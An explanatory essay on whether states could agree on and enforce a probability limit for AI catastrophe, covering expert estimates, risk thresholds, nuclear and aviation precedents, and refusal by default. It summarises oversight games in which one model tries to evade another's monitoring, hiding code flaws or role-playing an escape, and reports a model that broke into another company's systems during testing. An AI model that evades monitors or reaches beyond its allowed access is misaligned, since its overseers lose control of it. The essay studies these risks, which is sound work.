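# Whether states could agree on a probability of AI catastrophe they cannot measure

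## What a probability limit would require, and why the probability cannot be measured

A probability limit on AI training is a proposed rule under which an international body would approve a planned training run only if the probability of catastrophe were below a stated number, such as one in a million. A training run is the long, expensive computation in which a model learns from data. The rule would apply to frontier models, which are large general-purpose systems (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Aviation and nuclear regulators have worked with limits of this form for decades. But nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it differ by factors of a hundred or more, so it is unclear whether states could agree on such a rule, or apply it if they did.

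*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad forms of the feared catastrophes. People could turn a very capable AI system into a weapon, or they could lose control of the system itself. The odds of this became headline news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to human intentions, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Financial Express) reports that Hubinger was not speaking for Anthropic and later said that the risk from today's models remains low.

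The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, whether he also saw more than a 10% chance. He said 10% seemed not unreasonable and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. In the same interview, he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. A month earlier he had told CNN the chance was 10 to 20%, and Scribner quotes him dismissing all such figures as "a wild guess".

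Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave no number at all. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him outright what percent chance he saw, in an exchange that The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* prints, and Amodei answered that there was some chance but "not all that high". He added that a bare percentage sounds like a roll of the dice, when the outcome depends on which path companies and governments take. (He used to be freer with figures: Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalls him offering 25% the year before.)

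Suppose an approval body had a limit of one in 10,000 and received an application for a new run the week after these interviews. Hubinger's figure is at least a thousand times the limit. But it covers everything anyone builds over ten years, and Hubinger thinks today's models carry little risk, so the body could not use his figure to approve or refuse the application. Hinton warns that his own number is a guess. Amodei's answer depends on future decisions, some of which the body itself would make.

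### Two agreements

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. A risk threshold is then the maximum acceptable level of estimated risk. A capability threshold is a limit on what an AI system can do, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, and is used in place of a direct estimate of risk. Companies mostly use capability thresholds. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts, which excludes estimates they give in posts on X or television interviews. An organiser asks all the experts the same exactly worded question, usually has them give reasons and reconsider, and combines their answers by a rule fixed in advance.

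The word "estimated" in the definition of a risk threshold matters because nobody knows the true risk. A regulator can only compare the limit with somebody's estimate, and a treaty would have to specify whose estimate to use.

States would therefore need two agreements. The first is on the limit itself, which is a value judgment about how much chance of mass death is worth accepting for new medicines, economic growth or military advantage. Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs involved: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. No experiment will settle them. Countries' interests also differ. The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomacy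 platform on AI safety. Much of the benefit of a frontier training run would presumably go to those two countries first, but the risk of extinction is shared by everyone, so a country with no frontier developer has a clear reason to want a stricter limit.

States would also have to agree on whether a given run falls below the limit. This is a factual question whose answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Governments could sign a treaty setting the limit at one in a million and then disagree about every application.

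In practice, states would have trouble keeping the limit separate from the estimate. A government that has signed a strict limit but wants its own company's run to go ahead can still dispute the estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may create an incentive for artificially low estimates. They are writing about companies and regulators, but the incentive would be at least as strong for a state in a race with a rival. Signatures under a very low limit would therefore be weak evidence of agreement, because a state gives up little by signing if it expects its own experts to always produce an estimate below the limit.

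### What the limit is a limit on

To set a limit such as "one in a million", drafters would first have to define the harm it covers. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" for the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Even one person's estimate can be reported as applying to different harms. In a 2025 interview reported by Fortune, Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems take over, with no date attached. Miailhe cites the same 10 to 20% as the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years. A takeover need not kill everyone, and the BBC's question covered only a decade. A steady 10% risk per decade comes to 27% over thirty years. "Catastrophic" can be broader still. In a survey by a group at MIT and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm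 from false information at 12.8% for 2025 to 2030, presumably counting harms far short of extinction.

Some warnings contain no number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, spoke the same week of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A body could in principle work with words like these, but regulators elsewhere very rarely do. Koessler and colleagues find that limits usually set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity. For example, a regulator might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths, but only a far smaller chance of a million.

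A probability limit also needs a unit of exposure. US aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Hours and years suit continuous activities, but a training run ends, and the harm may come much later, when the company uses the model internally, releases it, or has it stolen. Whoever set a limit for training runs would have to decide how far ahead to count harm, and whether to include harm done by a later model that the first one helped to design.

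A limit per run is also a poor guide to the total risk. If every run carries a risk of exactly *p*, the limit, then the chance that at least one of *n* runs ends in catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the limit is one in a thousand and there are 20 frontier runs a year (both figures invented for the example). Over ten years, or 200 runs, the total risk is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. That is well above Hubinger's 10%, even though every developer complied. To hold the ten-year total to 1%, the body would have to set the limit per run at about one in 20,000. The runs don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, as long as each run's risk was exactly at the limit given what people knew when they approved it.

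Drafters could instead cap the total risk per year or for all time. That would fix the arithmetic, but governments could then fight over the allowance, since one might be refused a training run because a rival's earlier run had used up that year's limit.

Finally, the limit could apply to the absolute risk or to the increase that one run causes. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a limit on the increase, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to do a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This is sensible for crime, because there would be criminals anyway. But an increase needs a baseline, which here is what would have happened without the run. If a rival is going to train a similar model next month, refusing this run changes almost nothing, so the increase is close to zero. The rival can reason the same way,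 so both runs stay within the limit, as do the next two, and the total risk keeps rising.

Developers already make this argument. CBS News quotes Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge and make the risk very high. On that view, a training run by a careful company lowers the risk, so a rule that limits increases in risk would allow it whatever the model could do. A body with authority over all developers could instead judge the increase against a world in which nobody trains a model at that level, but it would then have to trust every state to comply.

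### From a forecast to a single run

Forecasting tournaments have asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their participants disagreed widely. Even an agreed forecast would not be enough to set a limit for each training run, because it would not show how the risk is divided among runs. Suppose all governments accepted a figure of 5% by 2100 from all AI systems together, and developers will carry out 1,000 frontier runs in that time (again, invented numbers). If the danger is spread evenly, each run carries about one chance in 20,000. If it comes entirely from one run, the first to produce a system that can outwit its makers, that run carries 5% and the other 999 carry none. An approval body needs to know which case it is in and which run it is reviewing, and the forecast provides neither. Part of the 5% may not come from any single run, if the route to disaster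 is that society slowly hands its decisions to thousands of systems, each harmless on its own.

Another problem is that the overall probability of catastrophe is an average of the risks on Amodei's good and bad paths, weighted by how likely each path is. An overall 10% could come from even odds between a path with a 1% risk and a path with a 19% risk. A forecaster who says 10% has already guessed how well governments will regulate, and the approval body is part of that regulation. The body needs to know the risk if it allows the run and the risk if it refuses, and it cannot recover those two numbers from their average.

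### Why nobody can measure it

In ordinary speech, "probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is a count of how often something happened, such as how many flights out of a given number crashed. A degree of belief is how confident a person is that something will happen, given the evidence they have, and it can be expressed as the odds at which they would bet. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, though it may be a well-reasoned one. People can check a forecaster's degrees of belief in bulk, by seeing whether the things they called 10% likely happened about a tenth of the time, but they cannot check a single one this way. For a treaty, measuring a probability would mean making an observation that two distrustful governments could both repeat and that would settle the figure between them. Counting flights and crashes comes close to this, but nobody has proposed anything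 comparable for the chance that the next frontier model leads to human extinction.

It also matters whether a percentage describes chance or ignorance. If one face of a ten-sided die kills the player, ten rolls carry a 65% chance of death, and no amount of study beforehand will reduce it. A sealed box, by contrast, either contains a bomb or doesn't, and a player who knows very little might think a bomb is 10% likely. Opening the box ten times is no more dangerous than opening it once, and an X-ray would move her estimate close to 0 or 100%.

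Most of the uncertainty about AI seems to be like the box. Whether a given way of training produces a system that people can control is presumably a fact about that way of training, and researchers don't yet know it. (Amodei's objection to the dice is related but different, since his paths are things people choose.) If this is right, an estimate near 10% is mainly a reason to find out more. The estimate will also change a lot as evidence comes in, and two governments with different evidence can reach very different numbers without either making a mistake. Fortune quotes Hinton saying that the probability of a takeover is very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, and that pretty much all experts can agree on this. They may not agree on anything narrower, and an approval body could not make decisions using a range that wide.

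Even where people can count failures, small probabilities are hard to demonstrate. If a machine fails with probability *p* in any given hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very nearly e⁻ᵖⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made that result less than 5% likely. These are the values for which *pn* is greater than the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Demonstrating the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour would therefore take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries. Aircraft engineers instead calculate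 the one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of parts they can test.

To show from the record alone that the risk per training run is below one in a thousand, a body would need 3,000 runs in a row without a catastrophe, which would take 150 years at 20 runs a year. Hours of flight in the same type of aircraft more or less repeat one experiment, but frontier training runs do not, because each by definition produces a model at or beyond the level of the best existing ones. A clean record with last year's models therefore does not measure the risk from new ones. This is why Hubinger can consistently call today's models low-risk and put the risk for the decade above 10%.

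No such test exists for extinction. The first failure would kill the testers along with everyone else, and anyone alive to count past human extinctions will count zero, however large the risk was. Smaller accidents do leave a record. According to CBS News, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. A body could learn from such cases how often safeguards fail, but not how often a failed safeguard leads to millions of deaths, since that has not happened yet. Koessler and colleagues name historical data, models and expert judgment as sources for estimating a likelihood. Without historical data on AI catastrophes, a probability limit would have to rest on the other two.

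### What exists in late 2026

AI has no approval body and no agreed probability limit. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each company could choose whether to state these as capabilities, as risk estimates or in some other way. Miailhe, writing in The Korea Times in September 2026, counts nine of twelve leading companies with some sort of threshold, but no common benchmark. He treats binding rules and an international enforcement body as still to be built. Amodei's plan of the same month, as NDTV describes it, would place independent evaluators inside companies and have developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. It would then seek coordination with authoritarian governments, but it contains no probability limit.

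Miailhe hopes that a shared vocabulary can come first, and he points to the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set common definitions and created a forum for comparing data, but it put no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later. A similar convention could settle the questions about units raised above, and states could start on them now. But between the two ozone treaties, researchers also published the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer, which other governments could confirm with their own instruments.

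## The case for a fixed limit, and for refusal where safety cannot be shown

No treaty contains a probability limit for AI, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed one. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people will tolerate a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million from nuclear power, the risk of human extinction they accept should be far lower, somewhere from one in 100 million down to one in a billion. He seems to mean a yearly risk, since Shortform's summary of a podcast he recorded around the same time gives the limit as less than one in 100 million per year. The developer would have to show that a system met the limit before releasing it. The New World, which also reports this proposal, likens one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid.

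Russell's figures are rough. According to *The New World*, he starts from a meltdown risk of one in a million, ten times his other figure. Both are far stricter than the US nuclear limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor, cited in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). Russell may have in mind what good modern reactors achieve rather than what the regulator demands. If he had started from the US limit and still treated extinction as ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown, he would have arrived at one in 100,000 to one in a million.

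The step from the nuclear limit to Russell's limit for AI is lenient. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, so a limit reduced in proportion would be around one in eight trillion. Russell's limit works out at an average of 8 to 80 deaths a year among the eight billion people now alive, a toll that governments tolerate from many industries. His limit is therefore a judgment about how much risk people should accept, and nobody could derive it from nuclear practice alone.

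Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That ratio implies a risk of about one in a thousand a year, or roughly 10% spread over a century. If the 10% falls within one decade, as Hubinger thinks, the risk exceeds the limit by ten times as much. Russell's case therefore doesn't depend much on the exact limit, because the risks that AI executives estimate would exceed a much looser one too.

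### The argument from other technologies

The first argument for copying the nuclear model is that governments already limit the acceptable chance of disaster from reactors and aircraft, and it would be strange to hold a technology that might kill everyone to a looser standard. If anything, the standard should be stricter, since people can choose not to fly but could not opt out of extinction. There is also some evidence that the approach works. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) credit formal risk management, centred on modelling accidents, with dramatic safety gains in nuclear power and aviation.

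It is less clear that the public has accepted the numbers themselves. Regulators chose the one-in-a-billion figure, and few passengers have heard of it. Passengers accept the resulting safety record, which is that planes seldom crash, and AI has no such record.

Proponents also want the limit fixed before anyone has a reason to loosen it. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. An executive in that position has a strong reason to judge the next training run's risk tolerable, and so does a government racing a rival. If the government could choose its limit after seeing the risk estimate, it could always set the limit slightly above that estimate.

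Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also disapprove of letting the industry set risk thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, cites a survey in which between 51 and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a threshold.

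A fixed limit does not prevent motivated reasoning in the estimate. Proponents would address this by requiring the developer to prove compliance to a regulator able to check the proof. Who bears the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is poor. Raman and colleagues give the example of testers measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The testers can check whether the average result is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. Under the stricter test, a developer whose interval overlaps the threshold needs more testing, so one with thin evidence does not pass.

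The same reading would be very demanding if a body applied it to Russell's limit. A developer might have a best estimate of one in 200 million, with a plausible range up to one in 10,000. The application would pass on the best estimate, which is half the limit, but fail on the top of the range, which is 10,000 times the limit.

Raman and colleagues also ask for margins of safety. For a model that anyone will be able to download, they suggest setting the threshold at perhaps halfway to a human expert's ability. They would set some thresholds without counting the developer's safeguards, because users could bypass virtually all of them when the recommendations appeared in February 2025. They also want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same access would reach the same verdict, which two governments that distrust each other would need.

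But they don't supply a probability. One of their sample thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research by "y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%", without giving either value. Most of their thresholds describe capabilities, such as being substantially more useful than existing sources to someone planning an attack with a biological or chemical weapon. They concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. Their work supports Russell on who should set the limit and who should have to meet it, but not on his number or any other.

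### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-author of the paper by Engels and colleagues, wants companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The paper calls this probability the Compton constant.

The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped run the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, he and his colleagues considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of runaway fusion as "slightly less" than one in three million. The wording suggests that he had a ceiling in mind and compared the estimate with it, which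 is how a probability limit is meant to work.

The story is a shaky precedent. Engels and colleagues call it apocryphal, and their version puts the estimate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ (about one in 33,000), a bound some ninety times higher than the figure in the news report. The physicists were reassured mainly by an argument about energy. They calculated that heated air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the burning could not spread. A small probability could describe their remaining doubt about that argument, but the argument itself came from known physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a training run will produce.

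Tegmark, who puts the risk at 90%, complains that companies offer neither a theory nor a number. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He thinks a calculation that several companies agreed on would create political pressure to act.

Engels and colleagues show how such a calculation might begin. They had language models play games in which one model (the Guard) tries to stop another (the Houdini) from evading its oversight. In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The team gave each model an Elo rating in each role, like those used for chess players, and fitted a curve relating these ratings to general ability.

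They then used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability than the Guard. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 9.4% in the escape game and 10.0% in the code game. It was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, and 51.7% in a debate game, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

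The failure rates in the code and escape games are close to Tegmark's 90%, but they are far from a measurement of the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping, and that they instructed their Houdinis to deceive. They would treat the success rate as a guide to the constant only if the tests were more realistic, and they leave such tests to future work.

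Their paper also shows why a limit on this constant would be incomplete. If people hand control to a new generation of AI at regular intervals, the risk builds up as it does over repeated training runs. If each handover has probability *p* of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*) handovers. With monthly handovers, that takes 69 months, or less than six years, if *p* is 1%, and about 1,900 years if *p* is 3 × 10⁻⁵. A regulator could therefore reduce the total risk by making handovers rarer, even if nobody found a way to reduce *p*.

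### Proof for the worst events, probabilities for the rest

If nobody can give a probability for the worst outcomes, a rule could require a different kind of evidence about them. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine two kinds of analysis. Probabilistic analysis lists as many routes to an accident as possible and estimates how likely each one is. Deterministic analysis takes a short list of severe accidents and requires the system to withstand each one under pessimistic assumptions, regardless of its likelihood.

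A nuclear operator has to show that the emergency cooling will prevent core damage if a coolant pipe breaks and the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. In both cases the applicant either passes or fails, and cannot pass by arguing that the accident is unlikely.

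The US Navy goes furthest in this direction. Its SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarine hulls watertight, certifies a boat only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Probabilistic risk assessments don't count towards certification, because nobody can verify them. The Navy uses them only selectively, for instance to assess fire risks from new lithium-ion batteries, for which it has no historical data.

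Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that regulators should demand deterministic proof of safety against them. Regulators would use probabilities for all other harms. They sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance.

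Passing these tests does not show that the risk is zero. A plane that can climb on one engine can still crash for some other reason, so a pass is only as good as the list of accidents the tests cover. But the approach is attractive for an international body because inspectors from rival states can watch the same test and see the same result without having to agree on a probability.

Touzet and colleagues concede that no such test exists for the worst AI risks. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose physics they understand, but developers grow an AI model by fitting billions of numbers to data. Because the models are so general, nobody can list every credible accident. Models can also find ways around rules, and nobody can stage a real loss of control to see what happens. Touzet and colleagues call for urgent research into AI that can be proved safe, and they leave the choice of institutions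 to policymakers. A regulator who applied their proposal today would have to refuse any run that might plausibly lead to one of the worst harms, because its developer could not produce the required proof.

### Refusal without a number

Some campaigners argue for refusal wherever safety cannot be shown. A body that refuses by default needs neither a limit nor its own estimate of the risk. It asks the developer for a credible upper bound on the risk and refuses if the developer can't provide one. Hinton's range of 1% to 99% would be reason enough to refuse, because a developer who can't narrow it has shown nothing about whether its system is safe.

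The best-known version is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Russell was another early signatory, but Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

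The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, supports a similar policy for a different reason. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It thinks such a system would very likely pursue goals of its own, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that people could not survive the result. It favours an international agreement to halt this work, and believes that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe. MIRI's estimate of the risk is so high that it would exceed any limit a government might choose. But someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could still sign the Statement, because scientists haven't agreed on how to build superintelligence safely.

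Refusal needs enforcement as much as a numerical limit does. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that governments could enforce a prohibition because building advanced AI requires a large industrial base that is hard to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. The data centres draw as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. Members of the agreement would respond to a breach with measures such as sanctions and export controls. Miotti admits that monitoring won't stay this easy, and that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make it impossible within a few years.

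None of this settles which training runs a body should refuse. The Statement covers only superintelligence, and according to the institute's announcement, other AI tools could help solve pressing problems (Future of Life Institute). But a frontier model is usually one step up from the last, and its developers don't know in advance exactly what it will be able to do. A body that refused only runs certain to produce superintelligence might never refuse any, while one that refused every run that possibly could might stop frontier development altogether. To set a threshold between these extremes, the body would need to forecast what each run will produce and decide how small a chance of superintelligence it can ignore.

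### Is consensus easier to establish than a probability?

A test of scientific consensus has one clear advantage over any probability limit. For now, nobody can sensibly dispute its result, because no consensus exists. Engels and colleagues note that Hinton has put the chance of losing control high enough to make it the default outcome, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers that chance negligible. Two governments could disagree completely about which of them is right and still agree that scientists are divided.

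The Statement's conditions also separate the two agreements that states would need: scientific consensus on the factual question and public buy-in on how much risk is worth accepting. This would make it harder for a government to pass off one as the other when it wants its own company's training run to go ahead.

The difficulties begin when opinion starts to shift. Drafters would have to decide who counts as a scientist, whether that includes people whose income depends on the answer, and how much agreement counts as "broad". The word "safely" also implies an acceptable level of risk without stating it. A researcher who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe might call that safe, given what AI could do for medicine, while a colleague with the same estimate might call it reckless. A poll asking both whether superintelligence is safe would record a scientific disagreement where there is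 none. The organisers could fix this by asking whether the risk is below a stated level, but that would again be a probability limit, judged by vote rather than by calculation.

So consensus works well as a test for refusing but poorly as one for approving. That may suit its supporters, who think approving too early is by far the worse mistake. But some governments could use it to hold back a rival. If refusal is the default, they can block approval by remaining unconvinced, and their scientists can always ask for another study. Refusal by default gives other countries a reason to exaggerate their doubts, just as a limit with no burden of proof gives the leading country a reason to underestimate the risk.

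### Whether an unprovable limit is a ban

An obvious objection is that a limit no developer can prove it has met is in effect a ban. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million, which is about a thousand times as long as humans have existed. A proof of safety might not be enough either. Suppose reviewers think there is one chance in a thousand that a developer's proof contains a serious mistake. To keep the total risk below Russell's limit, the chance of extinction given such a mistake would have to be below one in 100,000, and somebody would have to show that too. According to this objection, if governments really intend to stop development, they should say so and defend the loss of medicines and growth, instead of quoting a number that makes the decision look scientific.

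Many proponents accept that the rule is a ban. The Statement calls for a prohibition, and so does Miotti. They reply that the ban comes with conditions for lifting it, and that any licensing system bans whatever can't yet meet its terms. Aircraft manufacturers can't prove a risk of one in a billion from the record either, but they can calculate it from tested parts. If AI developers have no equivalent, proponents see that as a reason to refuse approval rather than a fault in the rule. The rule might also help produce the missing evidence. Raman and colleagues think that making developers prove safety could lead them to compete to do it best. That would work only if developers believed that approval was possible. They might reasonably doubt it at a limit of one in 100 million, and a limit of one in 100,000 might do more for safety research.

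The history of nuclear power gives this reply limited support. Touzet and colleagues date the first large-scale use of probabilistic risk models to a 1975 reactor study, when commercial reactors had been running for almost twenty years. A regulator in the 1950s who insisted on a calculated meltdown risk would have had to refuse every reactor. The industry developed its risk estimates only after years of operating experience, which included accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did a lot to persuade the industry that it needed the new methods. Russell and Tegmark can answer that engineers could learn from Three Mile Island because they survived it. Engels and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to control the first superhuman systems, and if they are right, a limit set after the first accident would come too late.

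## The case that the estimates are too unreliable to bind anyone

Russell and Tegmark would have developers calculate the probability of catastrophe and governments act on the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such numbers. The two Princeton computer scientists republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they call current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. Their objection is to estimates of one quantity, the probability that AI causes human extinction. They think numerical forecasts are generally a good thing, and Narayanan himself advises a forecasting panel on AI. They don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead.

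### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. She can point to past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, and the choice matters more the less the past cases resemble the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that switching datasets might change an estimate of accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on the chance of Greece leaving the euro, which a forecaster could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For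 human extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. Deaths that AI has already caused would be no better guide, as the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, because they involve only today's systems.

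A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid end civilisation, yet astronomers can estimate the chance of it. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how much dust would darken the skies and ruin harvests. But an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and nobody has equations for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this much shakier than the asteroid work, and even a correct answer would leave open whether people could control the result. (The oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran are a first step towards a theory of control, but they are a long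 way from yielding a probability.)

Forecasters therefore have only their judgment to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends assigning probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, but they don't think anyone should defer to a forecaster's number when she has neither past cases nor a theory behind it. In the most careful exercise they know of, a months-long tournament, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of at least 100, and the participants' written reasons were the kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in. The tournament paid participants to persuade one another, so anyone with better evidence had a reason to present it.

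### What a state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and that the forecaster has to supply the explanation. A tipster at the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain a tip, since people can ignore it, but a government uses force. Their example is a restriction on models that anyone can download. The companies and researchers who benefit from such models would have to give them up, and the government could justify this only with a guessed probability.

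An approval body would face the same complaint each time it refused a company. The company would ask how the body arrived at one in a thousand, and the body might reply that this was the median answer from 40 experts. The company would then ask what the experts knew, and the body would have little to tell it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that satisfying every reasonable person is less important for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. This makes their principle a sliding scale, on which a rule needs better evidence the more it burdens the people it binds. That is easier to defend than a strict version, which would forbid much of ordinary government, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many tax, drug and planning laws. A ban on frontier training would still need very good evidence.

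But the people a rule would protect can use the principle too. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) interviews Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is as sceptical of the numbers as Narayanan and Kapoor are. She thinks the estimates vary so much "because we are clueless". She also says that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compares AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crash. A company that trains a frontier model is acting on a belief that the model is safe enough, and reasonable people reject that belief too. If a government owes an explanation to a company it stops, somebody presumably owes one to the people the company puts at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat leaving developers alone as the neutral choice, which needs no special defence, while Russell would say it needs defending more than any other choice.

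The principle also fits a treaty awkwardly, because it comes from liberal democracy and a treaty on frontier AI would need to include China. The objection is somewhat weaker between states, since a government that signs has agreed to the procedure, even if it dislikes a particular result. It still applies fully inside each democracy, where ministers would have to defend a refusal to companies and voters who never agreed to the procedure.

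### Whether track records can help

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning if she has been right before. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Tetlock's method as pinning a forecast to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Forecasters would have to earn their reputations on other questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the skill carries over. Few people would believe a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

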